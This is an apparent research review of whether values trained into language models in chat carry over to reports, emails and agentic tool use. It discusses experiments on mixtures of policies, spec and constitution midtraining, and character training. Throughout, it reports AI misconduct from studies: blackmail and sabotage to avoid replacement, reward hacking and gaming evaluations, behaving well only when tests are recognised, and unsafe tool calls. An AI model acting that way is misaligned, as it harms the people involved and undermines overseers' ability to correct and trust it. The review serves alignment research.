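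In an example with invented numbers, the museum's model has two policies. The careful policy hedges on 95% of doubtful dates and the clerk policy on 5%. Before training, the selector gives the careful policy a weight of 0.2 in both chat and reports, so the model hedges on 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5% = 23% of doubtful dates. Training then raises that weight by a lot in chat and by less in reports.

| Situation | Weight on the careful policy | Hedging on doubtful dates |
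|---|---|---|
| Chat or report, before training | 0.20 | 23% |
| Chat, after training | 0.95 | 90.5% |
| Report, after training | 0.50 | 50% |
| Report, after training, with a good cue in the prompt | 0.90 | 86% |

The transfer ratio for reports is (50 − 23) ÷ (90.5 − 23) = 0.4. In the toy model of weights, a similar ratio meant that partly formed habits produced weak hedging. Here, training has left both policies unchanged, and the result in the last row requires no further training, only a prompt that gets the model to use the careful policy.

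A model that hedges 50% of doubtful dates could be using a careful policy half the time and a careless one the other half, or it could have a single, mediocre policy. The overall rate can't distinguish the two, but the pattern within a report might. If the model uses one policy for a whole report, and the careful policy hedges 95% of doubtful dates while the careless one hedges 5%, the chance that it hedges both of two doubtful dates is 0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.05², or about 45%. With a single policy that hedges each date independently half the time, the chance is 25%. A run of reports that each hedged either nearly all their doubtful dates or almost none would favour the mixture of policies.

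### Models built to resist generalisation

Researchers have deliberately built models that work like this. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, started with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and a set of easy multiple-choice science questions. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each question, then trained the model on 1,500 demonstrations from two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each begins by giving a name. After this stage, the model replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob about half the time, regardless of the label.

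Barzdukas and colleagues next used RL on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma's 65%, while its accuracy under label B fell from 40% to zero. This gives a transfer ratio of −0.40 ÷ 0.23, or about −1.7. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model can't have lost the knowledge it needed. When they trained on label B instead, Bob became dominant and accuracy under label A collapsed. The conference abstract of this work, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, describes the labels as formatting tags, which makes the parallel with output formats clear, but the tags appear in the prompt and the form of the answer never changes.

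The mathematics behind this is short. Barzdukas and colleagues give each policy *i* a weight wᵢ that does not depend on the prompt, and let the policies themselves respond to the label. The weights come from adjustable scores, and RL changes each score at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

where rᵢ is the average reward that policy *i* earns in training and R is the average over the whole mixture. Suppose Alice earns 0.6 under label A and Bob, who refuses, earns 0. With equal weights, R is 0.3. Alice's score then rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if this continues, every policy that earns less than the best one dwindles towards zero.

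They also prove that when several policies tie for the best reward, the one that started with more weight increases its lead over the others. Suppose a third character, Carol, answers correctly under both labels. Under label A she earns exactly what Alice earns, so the reward doesn't favour Carol for generalising. If Alice started out more probable, her lead over Carol grows. Similarly, chat training gives the same reward to a policy of being honest everywhere and a policy of being honest only in chat, so the outcome may depend on which was more probable before value training began.

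The effect held in variations of the same setup. Accuracy under the untrained label also dropped to zero in Qwen, Llama and a much larger Gemma with 27 billion parameters. The same happened when two kinds of question, one on reading and one on science, replaced the labels. In another version, Barzdukas and colleagues used six labels and twenty characters, each of whom answered under three labels and refused under the other three. RL on labels A, D and F selected the one character who answered under all three. Accuracy rose to roughly 60% under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E.

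A version with year labels shows the limits of the method. Three characters answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. RL on questions from 2025 made the second character dominant, and further RL on questions from 2026 made the third dominant. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. But Barzdukas and colleagues had trained all three characters to refuse those questions, so RL had no policy to select that would answer them. They present the experiments as proof that such failures can happen, and say that natural failures may not closely resemble the ones in the experiments.

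Alice carried over perfectly from label A to label B, which also counts against taking these results as support for format-bound values. Accuracy fell to zero because the choice of character spread to every prompt, including those where that character refuses. The experiments show that training can change which policy the model follows without changing the policies themselves. They don't show a selector that changes in one format and stays the same in another, which the museum example requires.

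### The name Claude and the word "you"

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence that the selector in a real model responds to cues. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 variants of a fictional scenario in which an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research. The AI was sometimes called Claude and sometimes had another name, chosen at random. Misconduct was much less frequent when the AI was called Claude, though still quite frequent. They suggest that under another name the model becomes detached from the character that safety training had shaped.

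A name is a good cue for an experiment because it contains no advice about sabotage. But the result could also mean that a model that sees an unfamiliar AI name takes the task to be fiction about somebody else, and writes what it expects that character to do. The model may still hold the value, just as a novelist who writes a murderer still knows that murder is wrong. This would be harmless in a chatbot but much less so in an agent with real tools, because its emails are sent even if the model thinks a character is sending them.

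The other result is that, after document training on Claude's constitution, experimental models answered open-ended questions differently depending on whether they were asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". The gap remained when later training included high-quality replies in line with the constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues found it even in Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the models still don't fully identify with Claude. One wording seems to call up material that the other calls up less well, much as *glue* brought back a word that *chair* did not. However, that material may only be knowledge about Claude, since a model could describe Claude's values accurately without sharing them.

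### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues propose that where value training gave too little coverage, a model reverts from its value-trained policy to what it learned to expect in pretraining. They think Claude 4 models in the blackmail and sabotage scenarios treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. Models have learned from plenty of science fiction how a fictional AI behaves when threatened with shutdown.

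They weighed the fallback explanation against two others: value training might have accidentally rewarded misconduct, or bad behaviour might have spread from training aimed at ability. They prefer the fallback explanation partly because alignment improved when they continued with RL, even in a baseline model that had received no document training. This is reasonable evidence against the first alternative but weaker evidence against the second, because that RL used only environments aimed at harmlessness and so couldn't show what a long run of coding or office tasks would have done.

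Better evidence comes from changing the fallback itself. Anthropic's fiction about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced misconduct on the tests, even though the later chat training stayed the same. The mixture shows why this could work. In the museum's reports, the clerk policy is in charge half the time and hedges on 5% of doubtful dates. Raise that figure to 40% and hedging in reports goes from 50% to 67.5%, with the selector unchanged. (The stories might also have moved the selector, of course, by making a well-behaved AI a more probable character in general.)

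If the fallback hypothesis is right, failures of honesty should follow a pattern rather than occur at random. In formats that value training hasn't reached, the model should do whatever is normal for that kind of document. Catalogue entries usually give years without qualification, so the model should give the museum an unqualified 1974. Careful local histories often say "about 1974", so a report written in that style might hedge quite well without help from value training. How badly the model does in a format would depend on the habits of the people who wrote such documents, as well as on how much the format differs from chat.

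### When training on one kind of prompt changes another

Training in one format often changes behaviour in others, which wouldn't happen if each format had its own well-protected selector. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and this cut misconduct on their agentic tests from 22% to around 1%. In the training chats a human faced the dilemma, while in the tests the AI itself had to act, using tools. Supporters of the cue explanation can reply that the cue was the moral dilemma, which was present in both. They may be right, but the output format would then matter much less than they assumed.

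Misconduct on the agentic tests also fell somewhat faster during training when the harmlessness environments included tool definitions, even though the tools were no use for the task. This fits the cue explanation fairly well, because a model trained to behave well with tools present has already been trained on a cue that appears in the agentic tests. The system prompts changed too, so the improvement can't be attributed to the tools alone.

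Experiments on Alibaba's Qwen models give more direct counter-evidence. In one, each prompt carried a tag for English or Spanish, and before fine-tuning the model answered in the tagged language. The researchers then fine-tuned it on English answers to prompts tagged English. It already answered those prompts in English, so its choice of language didn't need to change. Yet afterwards it also answered in English when the tag said Spanish. If a selector had kept the two cases separate, the model would still have answered those prompts in Spanish.

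The spread was hard to predict. With the languages reversed, training on Spanish did not stop the model from following an English tag. Training on a mixture of English, French and German tags preserved its ability to follow Spanish ones, perhaps because the model still had to use the tag to answer correctly in training. But a mixture of English, British English and Scottish English did not. Training the model to mention plants when told to made it ignore a later request to mention animals, while the same procedure with elephants and cats did not have this effect. The researchers found no simple rule that explained these results, and doubted that one exists.

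In these experiments, behaviour spread more easily when the training and test prompts differed by only a few words, such as a tag. Chat and a long agentic task differ by much more, so a real change of format may leave more room for separate selection than the experiments suggest. Even so, it is no longer believable that the selector always treats formats separately. Only some cues come to control a value, and at present we need experiments to find out which ones.

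### Restoring the cue

Unlike the other explanations, the cue explanation predicts that restoring a cue should restore the value without any retraining. Artificial cases show this is possible in principle. Barzdukas and colleagues point to password-locked models, which other researchers had trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password. These models keep the ability throughout, and the password restores their performance. In Barzdukas and colleagues' own mixture, before RL, starting the model's reply with "I am Bob" was enough to produce correct answers under label B and refusals under label A.

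A cue that tests for a learned value should remind the model of its situation without stating the answer, for instance by mentioning that a local historian will rely on the record. An instruction to leave uncertain fields empty would probably produce empty fields, but mainly because models follow instructions, and a model that had never learned honesty might obey it just as well. If the value training taught honesty, the reminder should have much less effect on a copy of the model without that training.

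Under the separate-habits explanation, a familiar feature can also bring back a familiar response. If value training taught the model to add a sentence of doubt when a human will read the output, mentioning the historian may well bring that sentence back, but it is no use in a field that takes only four digits. The two explanations predict different responses where training never demonstrated the right one. If the model had learned the value and needed only the reminder, it would leave the field empty.

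## The view that reasons and character carry over where examples do not

A reminder works only if the model has already learned the value, and the museum model may not have learned it from its chat examples. In each example, a person asked about a doubtful fact and the reply included a sentence of doubt, but nothing explained why the doubt was needed. If that is the problem, more chats of the same kind won't help much. Training would then have to give the model the reason for the behaviour, or strengthen a character that would behave that way in any format.

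### Shooting at an underwater target

In 1908 the psychologist Charles Judd described an experiment in which boys from the fifth and sixth grades threw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target isn't where it appears. One group first heard a full explanation of this refraction, while the other only practised. The two groups did about equally well when the target was 12 inches down. When the depth changed to 4 inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly and the others kept making large errors. The National Research Council uses the experiment to distinguish learning with understanding from learning a procedure. Judd gave no scores and didn't say how many boys took part.

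Hendrickson and Schroeder ran a similar experiment in 1941 and did publish their numbers. Darts tended to bounce off the water, so they had 90 eighth-grade boys shoot an air gun at a target placed first 6 inches and then 2 inches underwater. To the boys, the target appeared about 3.1 inches from its true position at the first depth and about 1 inch at the second. A hit had to land within 0.69 inches of the centre, and a boy who had learned only to aim three inches off would miss the shallower target by about two inches. Thirty boys received no explanation. Another thirty read a short account of refraction with a diagram, and the last thirty read the same account plus one sentence on how deeper water shifts the image further. Each boy kept shooting until he had hit the target three times in a row.

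| Group | Average shots to master 6 inches | Average shots to master 2 inches | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 | 34% |
| Refraction explained | 8.50 | 5.37 | 37% |
| Refraction explained, plus the sentence on depth | 7.73 | 4.63 | 40% |

The explanation helped much less than in Judd's account, and it helped on the first task as well as the second. Each of the three groups needed about 3.1 fewer shots at the second depth than at the first, so the theory mostly gave the boys a similar advantage at both depths. Only the second-depth difference between the boys given the fullest explanation and those given none was large enough that chance would rarely produce it.

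The extra sentence is the most useful detail for anyone writing value training. At the second depth, it reduced the number of shots the boys needed by 0.74, while the rest of the explanation reduced it by 0.66. Knowing how the correction changes with depth is more useful than knowing that light bends. For the museum's model, the equivalent would be a document that explains not only that honesty is good but also what it requires when a record has no room for a caveat.

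The National Research Council describes a sharper result from geometry lessons. Some students learned that they could turn a parallelogram into a rectangle by moving a triangle from one side to the other. Others memorised a procedure and a formula. Both groups could find the area of an ordinary parallelogram, but only the first could handle unfamiliar figures. The others said they hadn't been taught those yet. These findings suggest that a teacher can deliberately supply the principle that familiar and unfamiliar problems share. They are consistent with identical elements theory, which allows the shared element to be a principle.

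### The general and the tumour

People can also extract a principle from examples without anyone stating it, though they often don't. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some of the people had first read about a general who captured a fortress by having small groups of soldiers converge on it.

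According to Pedone et al. (2001), about 10% of people find the converging-rays solution without the story. With the story alone, only around 20% found it in some experiments, but roughly three-quarters did when given a hint that the story might help. The hint contained no information about rays or tumours, so most people had evidently understood the story well enough but hadn't thought of using it. This fits the cue explanation better than the idea that the example failed to teach the principle.

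The support for teaching principles comes from Gick and Holyoak's later work, in 1983. They gave some people two stories with the same solution, for instance the military one and one about fighting a fire, and asked them to describe what the stories had in common. More of these people then solved the tumour problem without a hint. Two stories from different fields share little except the principle, so comparing them makes the principle easier to find. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that the written descriptions predicted who would succeed. The more of the key features of the converging solution people had written down, the more likely they were to solve the new problem, both before and after a hint. (Able people may simply do better at both tasks.)

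In most of these studies the tumour problem came straight after the stories, so people may have guessed that the experimenter meant them to be connected. Spencer and Weisberg found no transfer to the tumour problem when a delay or a change of context separated it from the story. People may therefore need a cue to use even a principle they have grasped, and both explanations can apply to the same failure.

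### What a set of examples leaves open

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. The museum chats fit "never convey more confidence than the evidence supports", but they also fit "sound modest when a person asks a question". Bayes' rule shows why more of the same chats can't decide between the two:

odds after training = odds before training × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the examples are under the principle than under the habit. Suppose the odds in favor of the principle start at 1 to 4, a 20% chance. The principle and the habit predict every chat example equally well, so the ratio is 1, and the chance is still 20% after 10,000 examples. If documents explaining the reason had first raised the odds to 4 to 1, the chance would stay at 80% after the same examples.

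A single example of a correctly empty data field could shift the odds even more. If that example is 50 times as probable under the principle as under the habit, the odds go from 1:4 to 50:4, and the principle's probability rises to 93%. Training a neural network is not exact Bayesian updating, but the calculation shows two ways to resolve the ambiguity: change how probable each rule is before the model trains on the examples, or find examples that are very improbable under the wrong rule.

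### One set of cheese preferences, two values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried the first way in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. Their method, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, trains the model on documents that discuss the spec, after pretraining but before any demonstration training.

Li and colleagues showed the effect using preferences about cheese. They wrote a spec for each of two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Both specs contained the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. After the document training, both copies trained on the same chats expressing the cheese preferences. The first copy then favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took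 more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had the documents and ordinary chat training, but no cheese chats, showed the values less strongly.

Identical examples therefore led to different values, as the Bayesian sums would predict. How reliably this happens is less clear. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as the released materials allowed, on six small models. They pointed out that the documents could make a model more pro-American all by themselves, with the cheese chats adding nothing. To separate the two, they calculated

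[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)]

where T is how strongly the model shows the value. The first bracket is the effect of the documents when cheese chats follow, and the second is their effect when none do. A positive difference means that the documents changed what the model learned from the chats.

Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no clear effect. Llama scored +0.16 for the American value but −0.04 for affordability, while another model, Mistral Nemo, scored +0.01 and +0.20. Three of the six models that had read the pro-American documents were more pro-American without the cheese chats than with them. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the variation is probably noise. The effect seems real, but it isn't reliable enough to install a particular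 value in a particular small model.

### From single-turn chats to an email agent

In the more important experiment, Li and colleagues changed the format by testing models as a company's email agent. While working, the model comes across information that it may be replaced, which it can prevent by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information or endangering an employee. The demonstration training had consisted of single chat exchanges, whereas this test involves long inputs and tools. The model also has to identify the opportunity itself, and behaving well means accepting its own replacement.

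The table gives the rate of harmful actions for two Qwen models. "Worked reasoning" means that the example replies included step-by-step reasoning about the spec.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the value training | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with worked reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then chats with worked reasoning | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues re-tested the released models and got similar figures for Qwen2.5, at 48% and 3%. For Qwen3 they measured 14% and 11%, so the chats accounted for most of the effect and the documents added little. The evidence for a large benefit from documents therefore comes from only one model.

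The subject of the test was also much more familiar than its format. Li and colleagues had written this spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. In it, they discuss why fear of termination can distort judgement, for example, and draw on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The result is good evidence that a value can move from chat to agentic work when the documents explain it in detail, but weaker evidence about dilemmas that the documents don't discuss.

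On both models, documents followed by chats *without* worked reasoning also did better than chats with worked reasoning and no documents. Neither documents nor chats alone matched the combination. Cases and explanations seem to work better together, and the National Research Council describes a similar pattern among college students learning a theory of memory. Students who compared simplified data from experiments and then heard a lecture predicted the results of a new study much better than students who had read a text before the same lecture. They also did better than students who spent twice as long on the data but had no lecture.

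More examples can partly replace the documents. Li and colleagues held the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of chat examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer chat examples to match the results of training on chats alone. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the chats had no worked reasoning, but only 10 times fewer when they did. With the largest sets of examples, Qwen3 trained only on chats with worked reasoning caught up with the version that also had the documents, and both came close to zero harmful actions. Perhaps the model can learn the principle from enough good reasoning in the examples, without any documents, or perhaps the test had become too easy to show a remaining difference. Li and colleagues ask for harder tests because of this second possibility.

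They also tested whether the benefit comes from the reasons in a spec. They compared three specs that shared the same five rules, using equal amounts of training data. One stated only the rules, one added the values and motives behind each rule, and one added more detailed subrules instead. The two expanded specs were about the same length. Both reduced harmful actions compared with the rules alone, so covering more cases improves transfer, as explanation does.

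Reasons had a clearer advantage against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5 this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. On Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. The museum's model could do the same by reading "always complete the record" as permission to guess. Someone who knows why the museum wants accurate records would find that reading harder to accept.

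### Advice to people in dilemmas

Training examples can also include reasons. Kutasov and colleagues compared several datasets on Claude Sonnet 4 using honeypots, which are tests that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. The three honeypots involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained the assistant on roughly 10,000 filtered transcripts of similar dilemmas. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, although every transcript showed the right choice in nearly the same situation. They then generated new replies using a prompt with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still made the right choice in the new replies, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. In one, it called the measure of its performance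 unfair, refused to falsify the data and planned to object through the proper channels. Training on the best version of these replies reduced misconduct to about 3%. Roughly three times as much data, 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

The "difficult advice" dataset, made up of chats in which users ask for advice about their own dilemmas, resembles the tests less. In one chat, a power grid's head of cybersecurity wants to let automatic defences shut down more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a limit, explains why the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up their approval. A model trained on three million tokens of these chats did as well on the honeypots as one trained on the 85 million tokens of test-like data, and better on an older version of Anthropic's wider automated assessment.

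Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The step from 15% to 3% supports them well, since the scenarios were of the same kind and the assistant behaved properly in both datasets. (The result was similar when they cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain it.)

The comparison between 3 million and 85 million tokens is harder to interpret. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude was given the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote each reply. Without that step, training on the advice data barely reduced the rate of misconduct, from 22% to 19%. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting for the honeypot replies, so the advice data may have worked with fewer tokens as much because its replies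 were better written as because it was less like the test. The rewriting may also have changed several things at once, including the replies' reasons, thoroughness and advice.

### A character that acts on the value everywhere

Unlike reasons, which are tied to particular decisions, a character covers decisions that nobody has thought of yet. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that if a model has a detailed picture of who Claude is, training it on some of Claude's traits will bring out the rest. In the museum case, a hedged date in a chat would then indicate a writer who is careful about uncertain facts, and that writer would also leave the date field empty when the date is in doubt.

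They tried to build such links directly in some documents, which stated that AIs that follow the constitution in one respect also follow it in others. The most effective documents looked like ordinary web text or discussed the constitution openly, as a student's essay might. Fictional stories were also useful because a narrator can describe what a character thinks while making a decision. Anthropic generated about 12,000 stories in which an AI sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in hard conversations. Few of them related to blackmail. Adding the stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, and a large mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitutional documents also lasted through later RL. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological health in the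 stories matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

They also turned each set of documents into chats in which a user asks about the model's values and the reply gives the same information. The documents taught the facts of the constitution better, but the two formats had much more similar results on open-ended questions about values, where the answer is closer to behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) made a less well-matched comparison between documents and question-and-answer pairs as ways to teach compassion for animals. The documents supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens and the answers about 0.19 million, so any advantage for documents there could come from quantity alone.

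A model could know the constitution without having the character it describes. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less, and they take this as a sign that the models had partly absorbed the constitution. But the models had also trained on different amounts of text, and more documents could have improved all three scores separately.

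### Rules that no example demonstrated

If reasons and character work as hoped, a model should follow parts of its code that no example has shown. Baines and colleagues tested this in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading runs to ships' crews. A clerk can follow a charter whose seven clauses share out the work, or it can pick the cheapest crew. The models trained first on documents about the charter, then on examples that demonstrated five of the clauses. On the other two, which appeared only in the documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy trained without the charter documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the figures were 37% and 26%.

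The documents clearly had an effect, but it fell far short of a full commitment to the charter. Some of that effect came from worked cases in the documents. In a smaller Gemma model whose later examples fitted both rules, documents with worked cases raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, and documents that only described the practice raised it to 37%.

A related test, on an invented programming language called Python 4, gave worse results for the idea that training on part of a character brings out the whole. The models learned eight rules from documents and were then trained on examples of four of them. They used the other four less afterwards, with one model's rate falling from 48% to 9%. Syntax rules are not much like a character, but examples that leave something out may teach a model to leave it out too.

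Baines and colleagues also found that a few contrary examples could reverse the effect of the documents. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of charter documents and 8,192 examples that fitted both rules. The model then followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two rules disagreed. When 164 of those examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew instead, the rate dropped to 13%.

This may be reasonable learning, even though it looks like extreme fragility. Only the 164 examples distinguished the two rules, and all of them favored the price rule. Even if each were only 1.1 times as probable under that rule, together they would shift the odds by a factor of 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about six million. In the email-agent test, the documents gave reasons for the rules and offered some protection. With 2% opposing examples, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, and without the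 documents it was 65%. For the museum, the worry would be ordinary data-entry examples full of confident guesses, which nobody added as value training.

However, the charter experiments don't fairly test whether reasons help values carry over. Their documents present exact obedience to the charter as the clerk's whole purpose and hardly explain why its rules are good. The documents are therefore closer to Li and colleagues' bare rules than to the spec with reasons.

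Baines and colleagues provide some evidence against the cue explanation. They reminded a trained Gemma that it was an AI dispatcher, or told it to follow the charter, giving only the charter's name. Neither made a significant difference, and only the full text of the rules did. If the model had learned the charter and only needed a prompt, the name should have been enough.

### Whether the reasons change the conduct

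A model may learn to state reasons as one more surface pattern, just as it learned to write "I'm not sure". For example, in chat the model with the 164 contrary examples went on describing and endorsing the charter about as often as before, while choosing the charter's crew only 13% of the time. In another experiment, models that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor test of whether it will act on them.

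Good conduct on the honeypots could also mean that the model has recognised a test. Both Claude models that Kutasov and colleagues used had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the models can't have remembered them, but they could still have noticed that the situation looked staged. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found no consistent benefit from training on documents about well-behaved AIs on its more realistic tests. It raises the possibility that this training makes models better at spotting tests instead of better behaved.

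A commenter on *Model Spec Midtraining* raised a related worry that a model that already has an identity might read the documents as a description of what its trainers want to see, and play along. The reply was that the method is normally applied before the model has any idea which model it is. The email-agent experiments were an exception, because they used models that had already been through chat training. So the best evidence for transfer to agentic work comes from the setup where this worry is strongest.

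The range of models is narrow too. Li and colleagues' agentic results come from two Qwen models, and Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with mid-sized and small Claude models, using Anthropic's own data and tests. With rates as low as 1%, it is also very hard to tell whether one method is better than another.

The most serious possibility for output formats is that the reasons work only when the model has room to write them. In Kutasov and colleagues' examples, the ethical discussion was part of the visible reply, and the model's separate reasoning was switched off. A model could learn from them to write a thoughtful paragraph first and then act accordingly. An email agent usually has room for that paragraph, but a model filling in a four-digit field does not, so the museum's model might go back to entering 1974. Li and colleagues' success with chats that lacked worked reasoning suggests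 that models don't need practice in writing the reasons out, but it doesn't show that they would behave as well with no room to write them.

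## How much value behaviour is lost when the output format changes

A model can write as much prose in an email it sends during a tool-using task as in a chat reply, so limited space can't explain why trained behaviour would fade in the email. The cleanest test of such fading so far measured the models' character, which is easier to recognise in a short text than honesty is.

### Ten personas in chat and in email

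The models came from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which trained three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on each of eleven personas, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving. For each persona, the researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model with those statements in its prompt answered a set of questions in character, and preference training pushed the small model towards these answers and away from its own ordinary ones. The small model then wrote 12,000 texts, some reflecting on its own character and some in conversation with itself, and was trained on those too. All of this training was in chat format. The researchers also trained a classifier that reads a reply and picks the persona most likely to have written it.

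In 2026 other researchers used the published models and the classifier to test a change of format. They covered ten personas, leaving out a malicious one they couldn't access. In the chat condition, each model answered 300 ordinary questions with no system prompt. In the agentic condition, each model received a long system prompt listing its tools and then a task from a user. It called tools and received simulated results until it sent an email. The researchers gave the classifier only the body of that email.

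They reported the results as macro-F1. For one persona, precision is the share of the texts given that label that really came from that persona, and recall is the share of the persona's texts that get the right label. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the poetic model writes 100 emails. The classifier labels 40 of them as poetic, along with 10 emails from other models. Its precision is 40/50 = 0.8, its recall is 40/100 = 0.4, and its F1 is 0.53. Macro-F1 is the average of the personas' F1 scores, weighted equally. Guessing at random among eleven labels would score about 0.09.

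On chat replies the three models scored between 0.86 and 0.94. On the emails they scored between 0.29 and 0.55. The original models, without any character training, wrote emails that scored about as well as guessing, and models that had completed only the first stage of training scored 0.18 to 0.26. So the training did reach the emails, and more training reached them better. If the original models would also have scored near 0.09 in chat, the transfer ratio lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. (F1 isn't a simple rate of behaviour, so this is only a rough figure.)

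The model writes these emails in the middle of a task with tools, so they differ from chat replies in setting as well as form. To separate the two effects, the researchers removed the tool material from the system prompt and asked the models only to draft the email. Most of the gap came from the tool-using set-up, and a smaller part from the email form. In the museum plaque example, working with tools would therefore threaten the model's honesty more than writing in the form of a letter.

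### How much of the drop belongs to the classifier

The classifier was trained on chat replies, so it may simply be worse at classifying emails. It also had no "none of these" option, so it had to assign a neutral business email to some persona, probably whichever one sounds most businesslike. This lowers that persona's precision and the true persona's recall.

The chat scores may also be inflated. Maiya and colleagues trained the classifier on replies to 500 questions from the same collection that supplied the 300 in the later test, so the two sets may overlap. The later researchers were reassured that their chat scores closely matched the published ones, but the published scores came from a different test, in which the trained model took over a conversation after the original model had given the first reply.

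In the drafting experiment, drafted emails kept more of the character than sent ones. The classifier's unfamiliarity with emails can therefore explain only the smaller part of the gap, unless the emails sent during tasks were also shorter or drier and gave the classifier less evidence. One could test this by prompting a strong model to write the same agentic emails openly in each persona. If the classifier recognised nearly all of them, the problem would be in the trained models rather than the classifier.

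A larger reservation is that most of the ten personas are styles of speaking rather than values. A sarcastic assistant that drops the sarcasm when writing to a supplier may be showing good judgement, and Maiya and colleagues describe character training as changing the manner of a reply more than its content. Only two of the ten, the loving persona and the one devoted to human flourishing, are close to values. The drop was also uneven across personas, and the models were small. The test is good evidence that trained style fades in agentic work, but it doesn't measure how much honesty a large model would lose.

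### Models that pass in chat and fail with tools

In a larger example from Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. These models had also become misaligned in other ways, so the researchers gave them RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

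The gap also appears when training goes beyond chat examples. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes training gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on a constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation. The training used documents about the rules, then example answers, then RL with a judge that checked each answer against the constitution. The trained models cheated less than the original model on single-turn tasks whose prompts revealed a flaw in the scoring, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful". But they cheated about as often as the original on one set of agentic coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating.

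On a test of harmful actions by agents, two of the three trained versions did somewhat worse than the original model and the third did about the same. Only the third version's constitution derived its rules from a further value, but that value was America's interests, which have little obvious connection to cheating on a coding test. The coding tasks changed the subject as well as the format, so either change could account for part of the difference.

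In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) came closer to holding the request fixed. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a plain chat version and in versions where the model had tools. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected data or filled in an approval field with an excuse. When tools were available, between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call.

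Those percentages are easier to interpret next to the rate for requests that the model had *not* refused in chat, which can be calculated from the published figures. The middle column below would be close to zero if refusals carried over completely, and would match the last column if they didn't carry over at all.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call without a chat refusal |
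|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat was associated with half the risk of an unsafe call for Llama, but with little difference in risk for Qwen. Command R's low numbers are less reassuring than they look, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

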